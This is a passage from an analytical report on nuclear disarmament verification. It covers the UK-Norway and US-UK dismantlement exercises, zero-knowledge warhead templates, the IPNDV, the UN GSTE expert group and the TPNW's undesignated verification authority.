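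The agreement gave the IAEA a later and smaller role than the Initiative would have. The two countries had to consult the agency early and let it begin verification no later than when the plutonium entered storage after conversion or arrived at a plant to be made into fuel or immobilized. By then the plutonium would no longer be in the form of a weapon part, so inspectors would not need an information barrier. The two countries would also monitor each other, but they could agree to suspend some or all of that monitoring where the IAEA carried out equivalent checks.

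Although the IAEA was an equal partner in the Initiative, it took no part in negotiating the disposition agreement. A different team of American officials handled the talks, and the agency heard about the agreement only when it was nearly finished, according to Shea. When he wrote in 2008, the "early consultations" had still not taken place.

Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States. In October 2025 the Russian parliament voted to withdraw from it, and Putin signed the law later that month. Russia therefore no longer has a treaty obligation to dispose of its 34 tonnes or to let the IAEA verify the disposal.

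## The UK-Norway Initiative on inspecting warhead dismantlement

From 2007, Britain and Norway tested whether inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could help verify that another state had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to make one. Their project began a step earlier than the Trilateral Initiative, which had dealt with plutonium already in a container. It started with a complete but imaginary bomb and followed it through the dismantlement building.

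At the 2005 NPT review conference, Britain offered to work with any interested government. The verification institute VERTIC helped arrange an exchange with Norway and then joined as an independent observer. The researchers came from four Norwegian laboratories and from the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper by the two countries, describes the project as the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state to collaborate in this field.

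Both governments had to ensure that the project did not breach Articles I and II of the NPT. They held the first exercises in Norway, in buildings modelled on those that any nuclear weapon complex might plausibly contain, and used a radioactive cobalt-60 source instead of plutonium. The two countries also swapped roles, with Norwegians as hosts and Britons as inspectors. The hosts therefore had no real weapon secrets to reveal, and the British specialists learned how hard it is to inspect with little information.

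### Torland and Luvania

In the scenario, Torland, a nuclear-weapon state played by Norway, had ten "Odin" gravity bombs left and invited Luvania, a non-nuclear-weapon state played by Britain, to verify the dismantlement of one of them. Luvania had no weapons to open to inspection in return.

The Norwegian team held a rehearsal in November 2008. The British team came in December for a "familiarisation visit" to see the buildings and negotiate the terms of the inspection. The slides of the UK-Norway Initiative (2009) describe cautious hosts who agreed to requests only "in principle" and referred questions to higher authority. The teams still reached an outline agreement, which depended on having an information barrier for the measurements.

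The inspection took several days in June 2009. Each morning the two teams met in an "inspector station" outside the high-security area to go over the day's work. The inspectors then handed in their phones and watches, pretended to change into Torland's clothing and walked through a metal detector. Torland gave them numbered notepads, collected these when the inspectors left and read every note. Torland's staff made all the measurements and applied all the seals while the inspectors watched.

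Before the bomb arrived, the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had hidden radioactive material in the dismantlement area. They had the area swept with both gamma and neutron monitors, because a host would find it harder to shield a hidden source from both, and then had it sealed. Torland supplied the seals, so the inspectors added glitter in a clear adhesive to give each one a unique random pattern. They compared photographs of a seal by switching rapidly between the old and new ones, so that any difference would seem to blink.

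Torland brought in the bomb in a sealed container, and the information barrier showed a green light. A few inspectors also saw the bomb's outer casing and compared its dimensions and serial numbers with Torland's documents. After each stage of dismantlement, Torland presented the core in a different container, and the barrier had to show green again, which it did all four times. Every other container had to be free of radioactivity before it could leave. The inspectors had the core's container sealed, and the exercise ended when that container reached a monitored store.

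Much went wrong. Torland had too few staff, so the inspectors sometimes outnumbered them and could take measurements unsupervised. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. Torland had covered the dismantlement tools with sheets, which could have hidden a shielded box for smuggling out material. The inspectors admitted that they had rushed to seal the rooms before working out how Torland might cheat. They also kept asking for more than the two sides had agreed in December, and the hosts became less accommodating.

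Both teams nevertheless reported high confidence. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that inspectors from a non-nuclear-weapon state could help to maintain a chain of custody, and the inspectors had good evidence that the same object went from the first container to the last. But none of the methods could show that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place. The researchers call this the "initialization problem", and they could not say what part a non-nuclear-weapon state might play in solving it. To identify the object, the inspectors relied on Torland's papers and a test for one radioactive material.

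### A less helpful host

The Norwegian sites were not high-security facilities, so the partners held a third exercise at an AWE site in December 2010. Britain now played Torland and Norway played Luvania. The planners used the same documents but told the hosts to put security first, behave as if they had no experience of inspections, and volunteer nothing. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* describes two days of role-play followed by a day of discussion.

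The Norwegians, some of whom had worked as chemical weapons or safeguards inspectors, expected a full briefing and plans of the building. Torland refused to release plans, allow satellite position readings or explain how the weapon's container was made. It let in only four inspectors at a time, for at most 75 minutes. Torland cited explosive and radiation safety, but it also found small groups easier to control. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes covered only their time in the room with the container, but the hosts also counted the time spent changing into protective clothing.

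The teams also tested a way for inspectors to trust seals supplied by the host. The inspectors picked two sets at random from Torland's stock and took one away to take apart. A host carried the other set in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight until the seals were applied. At several points both sides lost sight of the seals. In a real inspection, the host could have swapped in doctored seals at such a moment, making the random selection worthless.

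The Norwegians completed their tasks, but they could not work out how a host might divert material from the building and had little confidence in their results. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) reports that Norwegian participants still described the exercise as a turning point, because it convinced them that the British security concerns were genuine.

### The jointly built detector

The partners assumed from the start that neither side would trust an information barrier built by the other, so they agreed on one design and built two prototypes, one in each country. Because engineers from both sides had helped design every part, the host could be sure that the barrier had no hidden recorder, and the inspector could be sure that the design had no secret switch.

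The box consisted of a germanium gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered electronic unit made from ordinary commercial components. In 2009 its software recognized only cobalt-60. By 2015 it could compare the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 with an agreed threshold, as the Trilateral Initiative's equipment did in one of its three tests. The first version of the unit deleted the readings as soon as it produced a result.

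If the inspector had doubts about a component, the host could replace it with a spare and let the inspector examine the original. Even after a measurement, the inspector could examine everything except the module that had processed the secret data. The engineers wrote the software twice, once in a fairly readable language and once in a language close to machine code, to find out which version was easier to check for tampering. They kept the box simple because ministers and diplomats without technical training would also have to trust it.

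*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2015) reports two rounds of tests on plutonium. In autumn 2012 the team measured samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, watched by inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body. It then improved the software and in 2014 tested it on internationally recognized reference samples. The tests let the team estimate how often the box would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory. It remained unclear how to interpret a green light for an unknown object in a working weapon plant.

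The box did not test mass either, so a small piece of weapon-grade plutonium could have passed. The partners had recognized the need for a mass test after the 2009 exercise, but Torland's declaration did not state a mass for the box to check against.

Norway could not receive weapon secrets, so the design contained none, which allowed the partners to publish all of it in 2016, including the software. Any government can now study it. But both governments call the box a research tool. Although they designed it together, a host could still tamper with a copy between the workshop and the inspection, so the equipment needs its own chain of custody.

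### Templates and zero-knowledge methods

A more elaborate test than the one Britain and Norway built would compare the object with a template from a trusted warhead. This would come closer to identifying a particular type of weapon, but the equipment would have to store the template between inspections, and the stored data would be useful to anyone trying to copy the design.

In 2014, physicists at Princeton proposed a way around this. A machine fires neutrons through the reference warhead and through the object under inspection, and detectors behind each count the neutrons that get through. The host secretly loads a starting count into each detector, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings the total to a number both sides know.

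Suppose 1,000 neutrons would reach a detector with nothing in the way, and 600 get through a genuine warhead. The host preloads two detectors with 400 counts each. If both read 1,000 afterwards, the objects match at that point. The inspector never learns the 400 or the 600, and the 1,000 contains no information about the warhead.

A host with a dummy that lets 700 neutrons through would want to preload its detector with 300. But the inspector randomly chooses which detector goes behind which object, so this trick fails half the time. Over five rounds, the host would have about a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵) of going undetected. The Princeton group tested the technique in 2016 on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes and could tell whether two patterns were the same.

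Metal cubes are much simpler than a warhead. Zero-knowledge methods reduce the risk of leaking secrets, but two identical dummies would also match perfectly, so part of the initialization problem remains unsolved.

### How inspectors form confidence

The inspectors in 2009 and 2010 worked from the same scenario but reached very different levels of confidence. The 2009 inspectors had helpful hosts and were satisfied despite peeling seals and unsupervised measurements, while the 2010 inspectors had obstructive hosts and were not satisfied. The hosts' behaviour may explain the difference, but the site, the players and the task had also changed.

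Researchers at King's College London therefore ran more tightly controlled exercises with students at a reactor site in Norway. By 2015 they had run six, with participants from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Reistad, in *Disarmament Verification*, counts eight. They distinguished confidence, a judgement based on evidence, from trust, a belief about the other side's motives. The researchers controlled the technical information and the human factors in each exercise, and used questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation to study how students reached their assessments.

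*Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) starts from the view that secrecy probably rules out complete confidence, so verification has to rely partly on trust. Its qualitative data can help explain how people reach a judgement, but they don't show how often inspectors miss cheating. Students in a simulation also have less at stake than officials who must report to a government.

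Norway and the United Kingdom concluded from all their exercises up to 2015 that inspectors became more confident when they could isolate the object and keep track of it, when they understood how the plant normally worked, and when the host tried to help. Vague or inconsistent information made them less confident. The two countries warn that inspectors who get on well with their hosts may mistake this trust for confidence in the evidence. A dishonest government would therefore have good reason to choose friendly escorts. The 2009 result may partly reflect misplaced confidence of this kind, since the hosts and inspectors grew friendlier as the work went on.

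### Two allies fall out

Britain also had a much larger research programme with the United States, which began in 2000 and was kept quiet by both governments for over a decade. A 1958 agreement lets the two countries share classified weapon information, so they could test equipment on real warheads and components. According to NNSA (2017), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, minor issues at first turned into disagreement and mistrust during an early exercise in 2002 at the British warhead plant at Burghfield. The teams later found compromises.

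The most ambitious exercise ran from July 2010 to December 2011, with the Americans playing "Tachonia" and the British playing "Avalonia". *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the two sides negotiated which equipment to use and then agreed on detailed procedures. At the end, Tachonia's monitors observed the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead at Burghfield. The warhead was a realistic mock-up with real fissile material and imitation explosives, which made this a much harder test than the exercise with a cobalt source in a Norwegian laboratory.

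The two teams disagreed over who was entitled to check the equipment. According to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the monitors did not expect to have to explain why they wanted a particular check or why they rejected a device. The hosts expected an equal say, because a badly handled check could make it look as if they had broken the treaty. The monitors found the hosts' questions "intrusive and controlling". When they dismissed the questions, the hosts began to doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

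The parties had not settled in advance who was in charge of authenticating the equipment. They were close allies with no treaty at stake and no legal barrier between them, so secrecy and hostility cannot fully explain the quarrel. A treaty could assign that responsibility, and the 2010 exercise with Norway also pointed to the need for agreed procedures, which protect each side when the other's behaviour changes. Rival governments would probably have found the same misunderstanding harder to repair.

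NNSA still considers it technically feasible to monitor warheads and their dismantlement. But it warns that safety and security procedures at weapon plants are exceptionally strict and "not amenable to change", so inspectors would have to adapt to them.

### The Quad

In 2015 Britain brought the two programmes together by hosting the first meeting of what became the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, with Norway, Sweden and the United States. Over the next two years the four countries prepared a field exercise called LETTERPRESS, which they held in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former British nuclear weapons base. According to Plant, it was the first multilateral project of its kind to include both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states.

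The participants spent two weeks practising monitoring the withdrawal of warheads from deployment, which the next treaty is more likely to cover than dismantlement. They used the casings and containers of the WE177, a bomb that Britain had retired in 1998. The Quad States report testing a chain of custody through storage and transport, managed access, and methods for confirming that the host's declaration of the site was complete. The earlier exercises with Norway had followed one declared object without checking whether there were others.

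A senior Swedish participant told Plant they had never learned so much in two weeks. But by 2019 the partners had not published a detailed report of the kind Britain and Norway published after their exercises. Plant also noticed that the group's stated aim had changed from a "model verification protocol" in 2016, meaning draft rules that a treaty might use, to "model verification strategies" by 2018. He suspects that Britain and the United States felt more comfortable with the vaguer wording.

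### Research or display?

Margaret Beckett, then British foreign secretary, said in 2007 that she wanted her country to be a "disarmament laboratory". Critics suspect that verification research lets a nuclear-weapon state appear committed to Article VI while it keeps its weapons. The timing supports the critics, because the research gave the Labour government something to offer its own dissenting MPs. In March 2007, as the work with Norway was getting under way, over a quarter of Labour MPs voted against the government's plan to keep the Trident nuclear force.

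Plant, who had presented AWE's verification research at a conference in 2016, makes the most detailed case. He estimates that Britain spent £2–3 million a year on this research. The nuclear weapons programme was due to cost more than £40 billion over ten years, or about £4 billion a year, so the research budget was less than 0.1 per cent of the weapons budget. (Plant's own figure, less than 0.01 per cent, seems to compare one year of research with ten years of spending on weapons.) He also found no sign that the verification programme involved the military unit that carries out Britain's existing arms control commitments. Britain did not let outsiders check any of its own warhead reductions, and in 2021 it reversed course and raised its stockpile ceiling to 260 warheads.

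Supporters can reply that in 2007 the UK and Norway each attracted scrutiny merely for discussing warheads with the other. By 2015 the United States was about to join exercises with Norway and Sweden, and a much larger research partnership of states had formed. Plant himself regards this change as the initiative's real success, and he does not think the politicians acted only for show. NNSA adds that the necessary technology takes a long time to develop, so a government that waits for a treaty before starting will not be ready.

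The reply shows that the research was useful, but not that it brought disarmament closer. A decision that required some sacrifice, such as designing a new warhead facility so that inspectors can work in it, would be better evidence of commitment. For its new assembly facility, Britain promised only to consider how the building "might help to facilitate" verification. According to Plant, inspection should be a core requirement of such projects, and the Nordic countries could make their cooperation depend on steps like this. Judging by the record up to 2019, the criticism is fair to the British government but less fair to the researchers, who published their failures in unusual detail.

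### Who would employ the inspectors?

In the exercises of 2008 to 2010, one government invited another to inspect it. This let the researchers test seals and detectors without deciding whether inspectors would work for a foreign ministry, a group of states or an international agency. Under a real treaty, that choice would determine who pays the inspectors, who sees their report and which governments believe it. The participants playing inspectors encountered this problem in 2009, when they realized that other countries would scrutinize their conclusions.

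In December 2011 the two governments invited officials from twelve other non-nuclear-weapon states to a workshop in London, and American experts also attended. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop* records that several delegations thought no inspection system would be credible internationally unless countries like theirs took part. The delegates also discussed bringing in a third party, such as non-governmental organizations, but reached no conclusion.

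The initialization problem makes the choice harder. In a mixed team, specialists from nuclear-weapon states could confirm that the object is a warhead, and inspectors from other countries could follow it from there. Everyone else would then have to trust the specialists on the most important step. An agency with staff from many countries might be more widely believed, but it would need the same specialists and could not let its other staff see what they saw.

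## The International Partnership and the UN expert groups

Britain's exercises with Norway, Sweden and the United States never involved more than four countries. From 2014, larger groups also did similar research. The US-led International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) brings together about 30 states. The UN General Assembly has convened two groups of government experts and created the Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification (GSTE), which will first meet in 2027. These bodies may study verification, but they have no right to inspect a weapon, a store or a factory.

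### A partnership led from Washington

Rose Gottemoeller, by then an under secretary of state, announced the IPNDV in December 2014. The US State Department would lead it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In a series of reports, NTI had recommended that countries work together to find where existing verification methods fall short and to develop new ones.

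Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions* lists 28 countries in the partnership, plus the European Union and the Vatican. The only nuclear-weapon states among them are the United States, Britain and France. The others include American allies such as Germany, Japan and Poland, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria.

Fewer countries attend the partnership's meetings than belong to it. NTI counted 30 partner countries when the partnership marked its tenth anniversary in Geneva, but experts from 20 attended. Nineteen countries attended a meeting in Brussels in June 2022, and 11 joined an online event at the end of 2021. The pandemic explains some of the low attendance, since the Brussels meeting was the first in person for more than two years.

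From 2015 to 2017 the partners studied how inspectors could monitor the dismantlement of a nuclear weapon, and concluded that a multinational team should be able to do this, although challenges remained. In 2018 and 2019 new working groups studied declarations, reductions and technology, and the partners began to test their ideas in exercises. The third phase, planned to open in Geneva in March 2020, covers the whole life cycle of a weapon.

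### The 14 steps

The partners organize their work around a model that divides the end of a warhead's life into 14 steps. It begins when a crew takes the warhead off its missile or aircraft. Storage and transport come next, and workers take the warhead apart at the eighth step. The later steps cover the handling of the separated explosives and nuclear material, ending with the final disposition of the components at step 14.

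At each step, planners can ask how the owner might cheat and what an inspector could measure to detect it. The model also shows how a failure at one step affects the others. If a seal breaks between the missile base and the dismantlement plant, inspectors can still check that workers take apart whatever is in the container, but their earlier checks at the base are of little use.

The model tracks declared weapons, so it does not help to find hidden ones. A working group found this limit in London in December 2018, when it practised checking declarations of nuclear weapons at several sites under rules borrowed from the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty, a 1990 agreement on tanks, artillery and aircraft. NTI's *IPNDV Experts Tackle 14 Steps of Disarmament Lifecycle, Test Theories and Methods* reports that the group concluded it still needed criteria for choosing undeclared sites to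 inspect. It also lacked procedures and equipment for checking warheads inside containers. After four years, the partnership had described the problems of completeness and authenticity more precisely but had solved neither.

Another group studied reductions. One member, Hege Schultz Heireng, who co-wrote the 2010 Norwegian study on the role of non-nuclear-weapon states, found general agreement that disarmament should be irreversible but no common understanding of what "irreversible" meant. The Trilateral Initiative had left the same question open in 2002.

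The technology group's work was more tangible. Belgium's nuclear research centre hosted a ten-day demonstration of methods for detecting whether nuclear material is present or absent, the partnership's first activity to use real nuclear material. Separately, NTI supported the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers wrote software that seemed to compare an object's radiation correctly with a warhead's but contained a hidden flaw that would let a fake pass. The contest showed why inspectors cannot trust an information barrier just because they have read its code.

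### NuDiVe

Germany and France led the partnership's best-known field exercise, NuDiVe, at the Jülich research centre in Germany in 2019, and held a second one in 2022. According to NTI, the inspectors had to verify that nobody diverted material during a simulated warhead dismantlement.

In this kind of inspection, the host's crew works in private while the inspectors check everything that enters or leaves the room. The Trilateral Initiative had planned to do this with an entire conversion plant. These checks would probably expose a host who kept all the radioactive material. A host who kept only part of it would be harder to catch, because the inspectors would have to measure how much went in and came out without learning the weapon's design.

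The *EU Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2026) cites NuDiVe, the Quad's work and other projects as proof that states can address "critical verification challenges" together without revealing sensitive information. NuDiVe supports this claim for one task, guarding the boundary of a dismantlement room. It did not solve the initialization problem that Britain and Norway had encountered, because a dummy containing the right material would pass this inspection as easily as a warhead.

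### Russia, China and the money

Russia and China attended the first phase of the IPNDV as observers but did not join the second, according to Hiroshima for Peace, which gives no reason. In 2018 both sent experts to a UN group on the same subject, so they were still willing to discuss verification with non-nuclear-weapon states. They may therefore have objected to the forum rather than the subject. The US State Department led the IPNDV, whose only nuclear-armed members belonged to NATO. In the UN group, Russia and China had the same standing as the United States and could block any conclusion they disliked.

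Without Russia and China, the partnership can test its procedures only against the secrecy rules of three Western nuclear-weapon states. Russian or Chinese officials might object to a detector, a floor plan or a visiting time that the French and British accept, and nobody will know until someone asks them.

The partnership also depends heavily on the United States. NTI describes it as a public-private initiative led by NTI and the State Department. In August 2024 the United States was still promoting it to the NPT's parties in a joint paper with Switzerland, *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), which covered its first ten years. Two years later the European Union said that it continued to support the partnership. No treaty obliges the members to pay for it, and they share some of the burden by hosting meetings. Australia's safeguards office hosted one in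 Sydney in 2022, and Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, hosted another in Albuquerque the following year. The United States could leave without breaking an agreement, just as it and Russia let the Trilateral Initiative lapse.

### Two groups of government experts

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly asked for a group of governmental experts on the role of verification in advancing nuclear disarmament. Officials from 25 countries held the first of three meetings in May 2018. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states took part (the five nuclear-weapon states, India and Pakistan), compared with three in the IPNDV.

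This breadth limited what the group could agree on. In its consensus report of May 2019, the group found a need for "continued international examination of the issue in all its aspects, including verification". It recommended only that states and the UN's disarmament bodies consider further work, without specifying who should do it or whether anything should follow.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of some 120 mostly developing countries, wanted much more. In March 2019 it called on the NPT's parties to create a standing committee by their next review conference. The parties did not create the committee, which would have monitored and verified the disarmament steps that nuclear-weapon states took alone or under bilateral agreements. It would have had real reductions to check, including any dismantlement of retired American and Russian warheads.

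The General Assembly asked for another expert group in December 2019. One of its tasks was to consider the concept of a scientific and technical group within the United Nations, according to an early draft of a later resolution, *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). The experts met in 2022 and 2023 and adopted their report by consensus in May 2023. The European Union says the report reflects broad agreement on many political, technical and operational aspects of verification. But the report did not settle whether to create the new group, since the General Assembly was still asking governments for their opinions in 2023 and 2024.

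The final version of the 2024 text, resolution 79/240, asked governments specifically about creating a GSTE. It passed on 24 December 2024 by 164 votes to one, with one abstention, according to the UN General Assembly's *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). The resolution created no body. The early draft had provided for written submissions, three informal meetings and a report with options, so that every government could comment before the Assembly decided.

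Even supporters of the idea limited it carefully. In the *EU joint reply to UNGA Resolution 79/240* (2025), the European Union wanted the group to produce a "toolbox" of techniques that states could use in future agreements. The group would not negotiate a treaty, its conclusions would not be legally binding, and its creation would not imply that negotiations would follow. The EU also left open whether an international agency or some other body would carry out inspections, and whether the arrangements would be unilateral, bilateral or multilateral.

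### What the GSTE may do

Brazil and Norway drafted resolution 80/53, which established the GSTE in December 2025. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the resolution's operative paragraphs. The UN Secretary-General selects 21 experts from government nominees, looking first for technical expertise and then for wide geographical spread and gender balance. The EU had proposed 25 experts. The members serve in a personal capacity, and nothing they say binds their governments in later negotiations.

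The group will hold four two-week sessions in Geneva and Vienna between January 2027 and September 2029. Its tasks are to identify technical problems and possible solutions, assess what earlier projects have learned, let states join technical discussions voluntarily, and preserve the knowledge within the United Nations. The last task is clearly justified, because the IAEA lost its own working files on South Africa.

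The resolution suggests eight areas of work. Governments or the IAEA have already tried something in each of them.

| Area suggested for the GSTE | Earlier experience |
|---|---|
| Initial and progress declarations | US-Russian data exchanges under New START, mostly closed to other states |
| Removal of deployed warheads | The Quad's 2017 exercise at a British air base that once held nuclear weapons |
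| Dismantlement and storage of warhead components | Exercises, including those of Britain and Norway and NuDiVe |
| Conversion of nuclear material with classified characteristics | The Trilateral Initiative's plan for a conversion plant, never used |
| Elimination or irreversible conversion of weapon facilities | The IAEA's work on South Africa's test shafts and workshops |
| Placing material and facilities under safeguards | Routine IAEA work in non-nuclear-weapon states |
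| Checking the declaration of nuclear material once a state says it has no weapons left | The IAEA in South Africa |
| Means of delivery | Inspections under the INF, START and New START treaties |

The list covers the whole route from a deployed weapon to safeguarded metal, more than any one project has attempted. But it does not mention how to confirm that an object is a warhead, or how to search for undeclared warheads while a state still admits to having some. It covers the completeness of a state's declarations only after the state says it has disarmed. The areas are indicative, so the experts could add both problems when they approve their programme of work at their first meeting.

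The GSTE's decision rule is unusual for disarmament diplomacy. The group should try to agree on its report, but where it cannot, each expert may add his or her own view. At an NPT review conference, a single objection can block the whole document. If twenty GSTE members concluded that an international agency could safely use information barriers on warheads and one disagreed, the report would include both the majority's conclusion and the objection, so readers could see that only one member objected. However, governments can dismiss a divided report more easily than a unanimous one.

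The report goes to the General Assembly at its session beginning in autumn 2029, when the Assembly may decide whether to extend the group's work. The resolution also invites the Conference on Disarmament, the permanent negotiating forum in Geneva, to reflect on the report "as appropriate". The Conference would be the natural place to turn the findings into a treaty, but its members have been unable to agree on a programme of work leading to negotiations, as the European Union acknowledged in August 2026.

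### The vote and the wait

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft by 167 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted it by 170 to 2, again with 2 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Iran, the United States, Russia and India had asked for votes on the whole text or on parts of it. In the Assembly, three states voted against the paragraph that creates the group, and three against the paragraph on how it reaches conclusions, so at least one state voted against a central provision but not against the whole resolution.

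According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Brazil said when introducing the draft that the group would not meet before 2027 because of the UN's financial constraints. The resolution would then add nothing to the 2026 budget, and governments could discuss the group's funding when they negotiated the next one. The European Union had earlier suggested that the experts work only in English to save money. The Arab Group supported the draft but warned that it would reject future resolutions that used the UN's cash shortage to weaken the status of Arabic.

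The United States was one of two states that voted against the draft in the committee. Its delegate said the country shared the goal of better disarmament verification but objected to the "extensive costs" of the group and its process when budgets were tight, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The delay until 2027 had evidently not resolved this objection. The United States may also have seen little need for a UN group when it already led a partnership on the same subject, though its delegate did not make that argument.

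The UN had named the 21 experts by mid-October 2026, according to PressAfrik's *Désarmement nucléaire*, which covered that year's First Committee debate. Resolution 80/53 had already scheduled a briefing on its implementation for the 2026 session and put the group on the agenda. The GSTE will hold its first session more than ten years after the Assembly requested a first expert group, and its report is due almost three years after that session.

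### Preparation or substitute?

Supporters argue that states cannot develop verification methods quickly enough if they wait for negotiations to begin. The European Union made this case to the Conference on Disarmament in August 2026, saying that political opportunities "should not find us technically unprepared". An expert group set a precedent when it began designing a seismic monitoring network in 1976, twenty years before the nuclear test-ban treaty adopted one. Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, said in October that a bad political climate was no reason to stop this work, because states had negotiated confidence-building measures in periods of extreme instability.

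The European Union went further and said that the challenge was "no longer whether verification is feasible" but how to preserve and use the knowledge already gained. This is too optimistic as a general claim, though it holds for custody of a declared object, on which the exercises have concentrated. Inspectors can probably follow such an object through a plant, but no exercise has shown that an international team could identify an unfamiliar object as a warhead, and none has come close to showing that a team could find a hidden one. The IPNDV's own working group still listed both subjects as needing more investigation.

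Egypt voted for the GSTE but fears that such work could replace disarmament. Its delegate told the First Committee that existing national and international experience, together with the IAEA's role in confirming peaceful use, could already meet the needs that arise. He warned against using research on verification to distract from disarmament, or as "an additional pretext to delay" what nuclear-weapon states had promised. He also complained that the discussion had focused on the budget.

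Egypt's argument about existing experience is weaker than its warning about delay. The IAEA has verified the end of one small arsenal, after the owner had melted the weapons down, and it needed a weapon engineer who happened to be on its staff. Technical experts therefore still have plenty to study. The warning is stronger because a government that takes part in the GSTE can cite its participation when asked about Article VI, without removing any warheads from service.

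But to show that research has delayed disarmament, critics would need a case in which a government was ready to cut its arsenal but waited for the experts to finish. None of the cases from the 1990s onwards fits. South Africa disarmed before anyone had written a procedure for checking it. The United States and Russia declared their study with the IAEA complete and then declined to use the results. The evidence suggests that governments have disarmed or refused to disarm for other reasons and that research has had little influence either way.

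This is also a problem for the supporters, since preparation has value only if somebody later uses it. The seismic experts were lucky that governments eventually wanted a test ban and that monitors could listen for explosions from outside the testing state. Disarmament inspectors would need to enter a state's weapon plants. Technical work can remove an excuse for refusing them, but governments would still need a motive to let them in.

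Neither camp disputes this. The early draft of resolution 79/240 described verification work as neither an end in itself nor a condition for disarming, and Egypt quoted the 2025 resolution's statement that political will is decisive. The US delegate said in the debate that the obstacle was not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". He blamed Russia and China, whereas Egypt blamed the nuclear-weapon states in general. The two sides therefore disagree less about what experts can achieve than about which states are using expert work to hide their unwillingness to disarm.

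### What an inspectorate would need

An IAEA inspector in a non-nuclear-weapon state has a legal right to be there under the state's safeguards agreement. If the state turns the inspector away, the agency can report the refusal to its member states and the Security Council. The IPNDV and the GSTE have no comparable right. Cooperation with them is voluntary, so a state can decline to show them a warhead store without breaking any obligation.

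The UN experts have no declarations to check, because Resolution 80/53 does not require any nuclear-armed state to declare how many warheads it has or where they are. The experts can recommend what a declaration should contain, but they cannot compare a real one with a state's arsenal and publish the differences. The IPNDV has practised such comparisons, but only with imaginary weapons in fictional countries.

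Because of Article I of the NPT, a group chosen from all regions is also limited to unclassified information. The GSTE can include specialists from nuclear-armed states, unlike the scientific advisers to the ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The GSTE's members from nuclear-armed states may know why a proposed measurement would fail on a real warhead but be unable to tell their colleagues.

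The GSTE is also small. Twenty-one experts meeting for eight weeks will work about 840 days in total (21 × 40), not counting any work between sessions. Kelley estimates that the IAEA's nuclear inspections in Iraq took more than three times as much working time. The UN's disarmament office will support the group, and the UN's disarmament research institute may provide technical help, but the resolution gives the experts no laboratory, detectors or seals of their own.

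Of the two, the IPNDV has more of the practical skills of an inspectorate. It has trained people to play inspectors and hosts, and its members can test equipment in their own laboratories. But those people go back to their governments after each exercise, and no international body can order them to a site. The UN group has a wider mandate and a more durable place to keep records, but it will mainly hold meetings.

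Either effort could become an inspectorate only if nuclear-armed states concluded an agreement on what they would declare, which places they would open and who could enter. The General Assembly cannot impose such terms, because its resolutions on disarmament are recommendations. The Assembly can give the GSTE more time when it considers the group's report in 2029, but it cannot require states to give the experts access to warheads.

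## The undesignated authority in the nuclear weapon ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), or ban treaty, requires any nuclear-armed state that joins to destroy its weapons and let a "competent international authority" verify that it has eliminated its whole weapon programme. The treaty does not name the authority, and its parties had not designated one when their first review conference opened on 30 November 2026. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined by then, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026), so the authority would have had nothing to inspect.

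The TPNW was adopted in July 2017 and took effect in January 2021. It bans its parties from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from letting another country station them on their territory. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) counts 75 parties and another 26 signatories. The treaty relies on the IAEA for states that have no nuclear weapons to eliminate. Each must keep its existing safeguards and, if it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, conclude one.

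### Two ways to join

A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty before or after it disarms. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons*, part of a survey by supporters of the treaty, calls these "join-and-destroy" and "destroy-and-join" states.

The destroy-and-join rules in Article 4, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, apply to any state that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, when negotiators adopted the treaty, and eliminated them before becoming a party. The state must cooperate with the authority, which checks that the elimination is irreversible and reports to the other parties. It must also start negotiating a safeguards agreement with the IAEA within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months. The article sets no deadline for the authority's investigation. South Africa, a party since 2019, had disarmed long before the cut-off date,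 so it only had to declare its former arsenal.

A state that joins the treaty before destroying its nuclear weapons must immediately take them out of operational status, then destroy them under a "legally binding, time-bound plan". The plan must also cover the factories and other facilities in its weapons programme. The authority negotiates the plan with the state, submits it to the parties for approval and verifies that the state carries it out. IAEA safeguards follow once the plan is complete.

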